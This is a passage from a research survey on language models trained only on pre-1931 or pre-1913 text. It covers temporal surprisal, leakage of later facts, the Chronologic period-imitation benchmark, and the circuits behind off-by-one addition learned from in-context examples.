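| TypewriterLM (base model) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat version) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For a 100-byte description, talkie's average rises from about 114 bits for earlier descriptions to about 160 for later ones, so a typical later description is roughly 10<sup>14</sup> times less probable than an earlier one of the same length.

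Llama's ratio looks just like talkie's, but it rests on only 38 events after 2023. Llama's curve over the earlier decades is more informative, because it stays roughly flat through the twentieth century while the historical models' curves climb. This makes it unlikely that later events are harder for any model to predict. Some of the climb may still come from the dates, because Luo's team scored the year along with the description. A model trained on nothing later than 1913 has seldom seen "1964" used as a year, so those digits will add bits to its score whatever happened in 1964.

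The curves of the historical models start to rise shortly before their cutoffs. A study of classical Chinese suggests why. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as composed before 1840. The test text was the annals of the Qing dynasty, which historians compiled between 1914 and 1927 and which narrate the years 1645 to 1911 in order. Some passages are hard for any model, so Liu first divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same passages, and then compared later events with earlier ones:

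$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{relative surprisal for events after 1840}}{\text{relative surprisal for events up to 1820}}$$

The ratio was 1.38 for Lüshi-1840 and between 0.99 and 1.01 for four general-purpose modern models, which agrees with the English results. But surprisal also rose for models trained on older text that have no 1840 cutoff. One had trained on a collection that contains the annals, and its ratio was still 1.09. Another, a modern Chinese model trained further on an imperial library completed in 1782, had a ratio of 1.20. A rise in surprisal therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data stop at a particular date. The data may just contain much more about earlier years than about later ones.

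To measure the effect of the cutoff itself, Liu trained smaller models of identical design. One was trained on the pre-1840 corpus, and another on the same corpus plus later court records and books, which made it only 2.7% longer. The extra text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' surprisals differed by no more than 2% in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

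This is good evidence that surprisal depends on what a model has read about a period, though the relevant dates are the years the sources cover, not the years when they were written. Officials did not compile the court chronicle for the reign of 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so a corpus that ends in 1840 contains little about the two decades before 1840. Liu puts the real boundary nearer 1820. The same lag probably affects the English models, since many books about the 1920s came out after 1930. It should be worse for TypewriterLM, whose corpus is about 99% books, than for talkie, whose corpus includes newspapers.

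### Writing Python from examples

The event test measures how improbable a later subject is for talkie, but not whether the model can do anything with one. Levine and colleagues tested that with HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. They used pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the web. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function to complete. Each model had 100 attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

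This is a generous way to score. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

which is 63% when *p* is 1%, and still about 10% when *p* is 0.1%.

Even so, the historical models did far worse than their modern counterparts, which had seen code in training. The historical models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. Every correct answer they gave was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

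The most interesting success involves a cipher. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*, the encoding function replaces letter number *k* with letter number (*k* + 5) mod 26, the remainder after dividing *k* + 5 by 26. Letters near the end of the alphabet therefore wrap around to the beginning. For example, *w* is number 22, and 22 + 5 = 27 leaves a remainder of 1, which is *b*. Talkie reproduced the line of code but changed the plus before the 5 to a minus, which is the only change needed for decoding. Its function computes (*k* − 5) mod 26. For *b* this gives 1 − 5 = −4, for which Python returns a remainder of 22, the number of *w*.

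Levine's group say that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". It may, but a much simpler process could produce the same line. Language models have components, called attention heads, that can copy text from earlier in the prompt, so reproducing the line is easy. If a model usually copied it exactly but replaced that plus with a minus in one attempt out of 50, for reasons unrelated to decoding, it would have an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

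To tell these explanations apart, one could give the second function a neutral name and description and compare the probabilities of the minus sign. If the minus is much more probable when the prompt asks for decoding, talkie is using the meaning of the word. A model could learn from books on ciphers and arithmetic written long before 1931 that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. Applying this relation in a notation that nobody had invented yet would be a small but real case of carrying something learned into a setting the data lacks. A single success, picked out as an example, isn't enough to establish that this happened.

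### Facts from after the cutoff

All of these tests assume that the model saw no text from after 1930. Levine and colleagues' filtering let later text through, although they call models like talkie "contamination-free by construction". They asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, though it wrongly ended his presidency in 1937 and dated two 1933 laws to 1935. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in a caption and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in their main text. They report that the larger model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

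Later text can enter such a corpus when a library catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date, or when an old book carries a new introduction or footnotes. Levine's group tried to catch such documents with a classifier based on anachronistic word sequences.

Conversations with the model are a poor way to find what the filter missed. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Yet the same model can supply details of that war. Its output depends on the question, and a prompt about the distant future resembles the speculation of 1930 more than it resembles a stray modern footnote. In a simpler example, TypewriterLM was asked what "matches" means and described matching things in competition, leaving out the kind one strikes,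 although any household in 1913 would have had them.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested recall systematically. They described an event and asked each model what it was and when it happened. Under their strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and add a correct fact that was not in the question. They used another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to mark the answers.

| Model | Events before cutoff, strict rule | Events after cutoff, strict rule | Events after cutoff, year not required |
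|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 34.5% of 719 | 0.0% of 1,025 | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (best chat version) | 6.2% of 576 | 0.1% of 1,168 | 0.6% |

These low leakage rates are weak evidence that TypewriterLM's data is clean, because the model also fails on nearly all the events that its training data should cover. The 0.1% is a single event, and if the model recalled leaked events as often as legitimate ones, that one success would suggest that about sixteen later events were in its data. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in only a document or two and would be harder to recall. Talkie's result is stronger evidence because Talkie recalls earlier events much better.

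Luo's team traced two leaks to likely sources. TypewriterLM gave a date in 1918 for the founding of Czechoslovakia, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The corpus contained relevant passages from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalogue date for a series can be the year its first volume appeared, so volumes from decades after 1913 passed the filter.

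Chinese books were harder to date because the digital collections give no publication dates. In a first attempt, Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, into the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but had twentieth-century material scattered through it.

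The repaired corpus contained almost none of the late names and phrases that the cleaning rules looked for, but Liu points out that this confirms only that the rules ran. A search for other signs of late text found fourteen dates from the 1840s, mostly in prefaces, and a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model itself would have revealed this material, although one had revealed late text in the first corpus. When given the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, the earlier model's top prediction was the first character of the next reign's name. The repaired model ranked that character 203rd.

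A leak matters more for some conclusions than for others. Because talkie's training data contain some information about the 1930s, any impressive forecast of that decade would be suspect. The result of the event test is safer, since leaked text should have made later events less surprising, yet surprisal still rose. Leaked code would likewise have helped the historical models in the Python test, but they did badly. If a larger talkie began to write long programs, someone would have to recheck that result by searching the corpus for code, which the cutoff was supposed to make unnecessary.

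### A modern manner without modern text

A model can pick up facts from leaked documents and a style from post-training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its makers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. Next, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to various prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers the judge preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

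After training with a modern judge, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles", as Levine and colleagues put it, meaning the numbered-list articles common on the web. This could happen even if the judge never wrote a list. If a model answers with a list once in 50 attempts and the judge tends to prefer those answers, training can make the model use lists routinely. Manuals and recipe books were already full of numbered lists in 1930, but the old text probably lacked the practice of answering every casual question with one.

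So a list from talkie's chat version is weak evidence of how people wrote in 1930, even if its pre-training corpus is perfectly clean. The base model is better evidence of style. Claims about facts are less affected, because a judge that only compares the model's own answers can pass on little information. The conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 are riskier because they contain text that a modern model wrote.

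Luo's team tried to avoid the problem by restricting the vocabulary. Each answer in TypewriterLM's post-training examples could use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Modern models helped write some of the questions and select the examples, so modern taste still had some influence, but TypewriterLM never had to imitate a modern answer.

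The same team also measured how much an unfamiliar style matters when the subject is familiar. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, leaving subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in old-fashioned prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

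| Model | All questions | Without modern subjects | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie (base model) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (base model) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Removing modern subjects made almost no difference, even for TypewriterLM. Changing the style lowered the two modern models' scores by 7 and 12 percentage points and raised TypewriterLM's. The rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. Talkie's score hardly changed, perhaps because its corpus includes prose from the 1920s, which is close to ours. The range of its corpus is also a drawback for anyone who wants the voice of one particular decade. *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly strong at that task.

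## Models asked to write like people of the past

Talkie writes old-fashioned English because it had little else to train on. Users can also ask a modern chatbot for period prose. Its training data include old books along with far more recent text, but may lack the combination a user asks for, such as a given question answered by a certain kind of writer in a certain year.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914 in the same style. They also trained a small network to estimate a text's publication date. Its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century, and supplying twenty sample passages instead of one didn't help. In September 2026 the same three researchers and four others published *Chronologic*, a much larger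 test. Newer models do far better on it, but their text is still easy to tell from real writing from the period.

### Why "Victorian" is too coarse

*Chronologic* has 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question describes a context, often the genre, date and author of a particular book, and the model must give an answer that fits it. Some questions require the model to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, and others to write a short passage or a line of dialogue. Others test facts and reasoning, and some of these could not have been answered at the time. For example, a 1924 radio textbook could not have explained the advantages of an antenna first built in the 1940s. Almost all the correct answers come from the period texts.

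One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British politician who argued in 1835 for teaching Indians in English. The description names a history published in 1922 by Baman Das Basu, a physician and Indian nationalist. Basu answers that Indians took the lead and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote. One of the wrong answers comes from an official British report of 1882, which credits Macaulay's advocacy with settling the matter.

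A model with only a general "Victorian" manner could give either answer in suitably formal English. The report is the more Victorian of the two, since Queen Victoria died in 1901, but it is wrong here because a colonial commission and a nationalist historian disagreed about who deserved the credit. Imitating a writer at this level of detail requires matching what the writer would have said as well as the style.

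### Scoring the probability of authentic answers

The researchers can score a model on these questions without having it write anything. They compute the probability that the model gives, token by token, to the authentic answer and to three to seven wrong ones, some of them false and others in the wrong style. The model is right if it gives the authentic answer the highest probability. This method works only for open models because it requires access to the model's probabilities.

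| Model | Missing text | Writing tasks | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base model) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Talkie scores highest in every column. The two untuned versions of Qwen, a modern Chinese model, do worse than chance on the missing-text and writing tasks, where guessing would score at least 12.5%. The answers to these questions are long enough that style can determine which is most probable, and a modern model gives modern phrasing a higher probability even when the question specifies 1880. Modern models also wrote some of the wrong answers, which probably makes models like Qwen more likely to choose them.

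Talkie may have an unfair advantage because it may have trained on some of the authentic answers, which would make them more probable. *Chronologic* took many of its texts from the Institutional Data Initiative, a Harvard project that digitises library books, and Levine and colleagues name the same project as a source for talkie's corpus. *Chronologic* tested four other models for memorised text, but not talkie, by blanking out obscure names in 60 passages. None of the four filled in a single name in 240 attempts.

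The fine-tuned Qwen was trained further on 119 old books that don't overlap with the test. They contain about 15 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of talkie's corpus. It still came within about three percentage points of talkie at filling in missing text, so a model can do well on that task without having seen the answers. On writing tasks it stayed ten points behind, and exposure to the source texts could account for some of that gap.

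### Scoring what models write

The other way is to let a model write its own answer and judge the result. For 520 fairly clear-cut questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the model's answer with the authentic one, both unlabeled, and passed the model's answer if it was at least as good. In checks against answers of known quality, this judge erred less than 5% of the time.

The remaining 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, have too large a grey area for pass or fail. For these a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with several reference answers, some authentic and some wrong. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess, then turned the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer:

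$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

One question is how a US Army engineer of 1861 would have responded to the suggestion that rifled guns were about to replace large smooth-bore ones. The two authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's had −1.65. By the formula, GPT-4o's answer had less than a 5% chance of beating even the weaker authentic one. GPT-4o's conclusion, that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", assumes an outcome the engineer could not have known. When strengths are converted to a scale on which the average authentic answer scores 90 out of 100, GPT-4o's answer scores 16.

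| Model | Missing text | Writing tasks | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Large commercial models now lead by a wide margin. Much of talkie's low score reflects trouble with the tasks themselves. Its chat version scores 6.3 on filling in missing text, although the base model often gives the authentic text the highest probability. A commercial model can also reason at length to reach one suitable answer, but this doesn't show that its probabilities match those of the period's writing. A historian who wanted to know how acceptable an opinion was in 1910 would need those probabilities.

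The newer models do use the descriptions of context. When the researchers paired the questions with the wrong descriptions, GPT-5.4's score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other scores fell by six or seven points.

Claude judged the answers, but a language model may favour prose that resembles its own, and the researchers would need a different judge to test Anthropic's models fairly. They therefore asked six people to choose between pairs of answers. These readers agreed with Claude's scores 69% of the time and with each other 67% of the time. When one model led another by ten points on writing tasks, a reader had a 55% chance of preferring its answer. At that rate, people would prefer GPT-5.6 to talkie, which scored 39 points lower, only about seven times in ten.

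### Percentiles among authentic passages

Wording can belong to the wrong period even without an obvious anachronism. An 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow this way: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote that "the primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation". All the words in the model's sentence existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

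People and general-purpose chatbots often miss such differences, so the researchers trained two small networks to measure them. The first estimates when a text was written. They trained it on 66,000 passages, 2,000 for each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. The second estimates the probability that a text is authentic. They trained it on 29,000 real passages, along with imitations by various models, and it correctly classified 88% of passages it had not seen in training.

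A raw estimate from either network is hard to interpret. Suppose a question calls for a text from 1880 and the date estimator places a model's answer in 1907, 27 years too late. The estimator also misdates real texts, so the researchers run it on authentic passages of similar length from 1870 to 1890. If its error is below +27 years for 80% of them, the model's answer is at the 80th percentile. The estimator dates the other 20% at least 27 years too late, so this answer alone is weak evidence that the model's writing is too modern.

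A hundred answers at the 80th percentile would be strong evidence of a problem, because authentic passages are spread evenly over the whole range. The final score therefore depends on how far a model's percentiles are from an even spread. Write the percentiles as fractions from 0 to 1. Let *W* be the average distance they would have to move to become evenly spread, and let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the small distance one would expect by chance for the same number of authentic passages. Then

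$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max(0,\, W - W_0)}{0.5 - W_0}\right)$$

If every answer is at the 80th percentile, *W* is 0.34 and the score is about 32, ignoring *W*<sub>0</sub>. If every answer is at the 50th percentile, the score is still only about 50, because real writers vary. The formula gives a model's date fidelity when applied to the dating errors, and its human authenticity when applied to the estimated probabilities that its texts are authentic.

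| Model | Average dating error (years too late) | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base model) | 30.2 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| talkie (chat version) | 12.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on old books | 2.9 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

Talkie tends to sound too modern for the date requested, probably because its corpus contains more text from later decades. But Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when talkie's chat version was asked "what year is it?" 100 times, the median answer was around 1860. The year a model gives evidently doesn't reliably indicate which period its prose will sound like.

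Asking a model to write as if in a particular year may not work when the years compared are close together. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports an experiment that asked a model to write chapters of fiction as if in a given year between 2005 and 2016. The instruction had no measurable effect. Literary fiction may have changed too little in those years for the model to reproduce a difference.

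### Correctly dated but recognisably generated

Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scores 94.8 for date fidelity but 24.0 for human authenticity. If its answers shift only towards lower percentiles, that authenticity score puts its average answer at about the 12th percentile of authentic passages, compared with the 50th for real text.

The scores can differ this much because they depend on different evidence. To date a text, the estimator relies on features that change over the decades, such as the use of "primary driver". A text can match its period in these features and still have habits that human writers of any decade seldom show. In one example, a model imitating an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s described the shape of a walking-dress's sleeves, added a lace frill and ended with "which gives a light and graceful effect". An authentic sentence from the period lists blue piqué, white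 linen braid, pearl buttons, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, with no comment on the effect. Nothing in the imitation is anachronistic, but it names neither the dress fabric nor the type of sleeve, which readers needed to know to order the dress.

The researchers found that models also exaggerate, using too many thees and thous in dialogue for nineteenth-century novels and making female characters too pious. Such archaisms could move a text's estimated date closer to the target period if they offset modern phrasing elsewhere.

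A shortage of old text in training can't fully explain the low authenticity scores, because talkie scores only about 32. *Chronologic* attributes the low scores to a style that language models share. That is plausible for chatbots, but talkie's base model has had no post-training, and its text may be recognisable for other reasons, such as poor coherence. The authenticity network was also trained on some of talkie's imitations.

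Models also struggle to imitate present-day writers. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), Gupta and Ishihara asked six recent models to imitate individual Amazon reviewers. For most of the models, the imitations remained largely distinct from the reviewers' own writing, and each model seemed to have its own preferred wording. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it reused many sentences and phrases from the samples in its prompt. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models could partly imitate ordinary people's news writing and e-mail but struggled with their blogs and forum posts.

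Fine-tuning can remove much of what the authenticity network detects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 340 questions and answers based on old books raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 and its score on writing tasks by ten points, but lowered its score on missing text from 65.6 to 38.9. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity score much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

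Human readers are harder to fool. In a 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on passages from 1905 to 1914. The estimated dates of its output then closely matched those of real books. They also fine-tuned versions of the same model to answer questions, and showed experts four answers at a time, three by models and one from the period. The experts picked the real answer 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. If they had been unable to tell these two apart, they would have picked each about equally often.

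### Recognising a style and producing it

Models can often recognise faults that they failed to avoid in their own imitations. *Chronologic* took answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and showed each one to the model that wrote it, next to the authentic answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

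So a model can have information about a style that it doesn't fully use when writing. This may be because a comparison gives the model a good example, whereas writing requires it to produce one. But the test is easier than it looks, because it includes only answers that had already scored badly, and because a model could choose the authentic text for looking human-written, without having any information about what suits a Quaker periodical of the 1860s. A stricter test would pair each authentic answer with a real passage from the wrong context.

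The researchers suggest that reasoning may explain why scores on writing tasks rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6. Reasoning can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, had already reached 44.0. The comparison also doesn't show that a model could fix its prose by writing ten drafts and keeping the best, since all ten might share the same faults.

### Whose English the test represents

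Even a perfect score would apply only to one language and one century, and about two-thirds of the questions concern the years after 1880. The sources are also mostly published writing. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, object that talkie represents the past through the language of its elite, because white, male and wealthy writers probably dominate the English printed record. *Chronologic* partly addresses this by including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. But much writing was never printed, and no choice of books can make up for that. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that historical models represent surviving archives, not the minds or populations of the past.

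The human baseline also includes only people of the period. Nobody has measured how well living writers do on these questions, so the scores can't show whether a novelist or historian would imitate the period more convincingly than GPT-6 Astra.

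## Learning a false arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt

Scores for period prose measure how well a model imitates a style, but researchers can learn little from them about how the network does it. The mechanism is easier to study in a smaller task, where researchers can trace a single output token back through the model. In off-by-one addition, the prompt contains 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3 for the model to solve. A model that has picked up the rule answers 7 instead of the ordinary 6.

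Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose this task because pre-training text probably contains few or no lists of sums that are all too large by exactly one, even though the parts of the task are common. The web is full of correct sums and of numbers that go up by one. Some individual wrong sums are common too, such as "2+2=5", which has been famous since George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

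### Six models and a guard against copying

Ye's team tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4. Each of the 100 test prompts had up to 32 examples with numbers from 0 to 999, followed by a new sum to solve.

A model could get some of these problems right by copying. If the prompt contains 4+3=8 and then asks for 5+2, repeating the 8 gives the correct answer under the false rule, even if the model hasn't learned the rule. The researchers therefore made sure that the correct final answer was never the answer to an example. This mattered because Mistral and Gemma-2 scored higher when they could copy.

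All six models could do the task to some extent, and they improved with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2's accuracy was 33% with four examples and 86% with sixteen. Sometimes one example is enough. Ye and colleagues' 2026 conference slides show Llama-3 completing 2+2= with 5 when given only 1+1=3.

More examples help partly because one example fits many rules. The sum 1+1=3 fits "add one to the total", but it also fits "double the first number, then add the second", which makes 2+2 equal 6 instead of 5. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using nine false versions of arithmetic. With one example, GPT-5 scored up to 59 percentage points higher when they also accepted answers based on a different rule that fitted the example. With sixteen or more examples, the difference almost disappeared.

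Consistency among the examples also matters. Qwen2.5 14B reverted to ordinary arithmetic in 14.5% of its answers when 64 examples all followed one false rule, and in 44.5% when each example followed a different false rule. This fits the idea that a model infers what kind of source produced the text, since only consistent examples suggest a source that follows its own rule.

### Induction heads

A simpler mechanism for copying helps explain how a model finds the rule. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight and copies information mainly from the positions with the highest weights. Layers run in order, so a head can use what heads in earlier layers have copied.

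An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, a story might mention "Ottoline Fish" and later reach "Ottoline" again, with each word a single token. Another head, called a previous-token head, has already copied "Ottoline" into the model's internal record for "Fish". At the second "Ottoline", the induction head locates the position whose record includes "Ottoline" as the preceding word, and raises the probability of the word at that position, "Fish". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, point out that this takes two layers, because "Fish" and the second "Ottoline" have no information in common until the previous-token head has copied it.

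In ordinary prose, the same word is often followed by different words in different places. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, then returned to the Alamo and stopped at "San". An induction head in a late layer gave more weight to "Antonio", while one in an early layer weighted the two about equally. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but the principle stays the same.

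An induction head can only promote a token that is already in the prompt. It could help talkie reproduce a line of Python, but not change the plus to a minus. In off-by-one addition, it could repeat the 5 but not produce the 7.

### Path patching

To find out where the extra one comes from, Ye's team used path patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the example answers, one with ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and one with false sums (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and stored the output of every attention head. Then they ran the false prompt again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt. If the model's answer moved from 7 back towards 6, that head was carrying part of the false rule.

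The replacement affects only one chosen destination, such as the final output or a particular later head. Simpler patching lets the change spread through the whole network, so it can show that a head matters but not which route its information takes.

The researchers measured each effect using the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let *D* be the score of 6 minus the score of 7, or of the corresponding pair of answers in another test. Then the effect of a replacement is

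$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

*r* is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and −100% if it fully restores the model's behaviour on the ordinary prompt. On average, Gemma-2's *D* was 7.17 on ordinary prompts, or odds of about 1,300 to 1 in favour of the ordinary answer. On false prompts it was −1.26, or about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the off-by-one answer.

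Gemma-2 9B has 672 attention heads. Working backwards from the output, Ye's team found ten that directly affected the answer by more than 2%. One of them, in layer 39, had an effect of −27%. The team then found eight more heads that fed information into those ten.

### Function induction on the running example

The researchers call the mechanism function induction. On the running example, they think it works like this:

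1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the early layers compute the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3. At that position, previous-token heads copy information from the equals sign and so record that the answer was one more than the ordinary sum. The same happens at the 5 after "2+2=".
3. At the last equals sign, the early layers compute 6. Six function induction heads retrieve the recorded mismatch from the positions of the 3 and the 5, and add "+1" to what the model has computed so far.
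4. Four heads in the last two layers combine the evidence for 6 and for 7, and the model outputs 7.

The middle two steps have the same structure as an induction head. One group of heads leaves a record next to the earlier token, and a later group finds it. However, the later group retrieves an operation that the model can apply to a new number, whereas an induction head retrieves a token to copy.

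The researchers converted the model's intermediate activations into predictions. These were similar for the ordinary and false prompts until about layer 25 of 42. After layer 38, the predictions for the false prompt moved sharply towards the off-by-one answer, as expected if the model first adds normally and then adjusts the result.

Parts of the account are still uncertain. One of the six function induction heads is in layer 25, but the earliest previous-token head listed is in layer 29. Information can't travel from a later layer to an earlier one, so the layer 25 head must get its information elsewhere. The 18 heads are also not quite sufficient. With the other heads knocked out, *D* was 0.56, so the circuit recovered 78% of the shift towards the false rule but still slightly favoured the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, just enough for the average to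 favour the off-by-one answer.

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give some reason to doubt that function induction grows out of copying during training, even though the two mechanisms look alike. They trained a model with a billion parameters without rewarding it for predicting text that an induction head could copy. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Yet it learned tasks such as naming a country's capital from examples at about the same point in training as the normal model. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, it did better than the normal model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models clearly differed. They didn't test off-by-one addition, so this is indirect evidence.

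### Disabling the heads

The strongest evidence for function induction comes from disabling the six heads in step 3. With sixteen examples, Gemma-2 got 86% of off-by-one sums right. Without those six heads, it gave the ordinary sum in 100% of cases. Disabling six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

In this test, the researchers disabled each head by replacing its output with the one it had on the ordinary prompt, which might have pushed the model towards ordinary addition. But they got the same result when they set the outputs to zero or to averages, so the model can add without these heads and loses only the false rule. Disabling the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

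Llama-3, Mistral and Llama-2 also went back to ordinary sums when the team disabled the corresponding heads. Llama-2 did poorly on the task even before this, scoring 6% on single-digit sums, possibly because the combined effect of its heads was closer to "+2" than to "+1".

The rule is split across several heads in Gemma-2. To see each head's effect, the researchers took its output from the false prompt and added it to a prompt that only required copying, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Some heads made 3 less likely, some made neighbouring digits more likely, and one made every digit above 3 more likely. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how such partial effects can add up.

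| Effect of the head | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes both neighbours, suppresses the input | +2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Promotes all larger digits | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Suppresses the digit below the input | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses the input | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −3 | +3 | +1 |

If 3 started four points ahead of 4, then 4 would now lead by two. In the real model, nine heads together (the six plus three weaker ones) produced a fairly clean "+1". Their contributions changed with the rule. One head mostly promoted numbers two away from the input when the examples were off by two, but helped with "+1" by suppressing the ordinary answer.

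In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (2025), Hu, Yin and colleagues found that even fewer heads were involved in a simpler task, where 5→8 and 1→4 imply 2→5. In the chat version of Llama-3 8B, three of the 1,024 heads carried most of the information about which number to add. Removing that information from those three heads cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. They also found that when the signal from one example was wrong, signals from later examples often pushed in the opposite direction, which is another reason more examples help.

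Their three heads are in layers 13 and 15 of 32, whereas Ye's team found Llama-3's function induction heads in layers 23 and 26. The two groups used different versions of the model, but the order of operations could also explain the difference. In off-by-one addition, the model must compute the ordinary sum before it can add one, so the adjustment has to come later.

### Ciphers, multiple choice and base-8 addition

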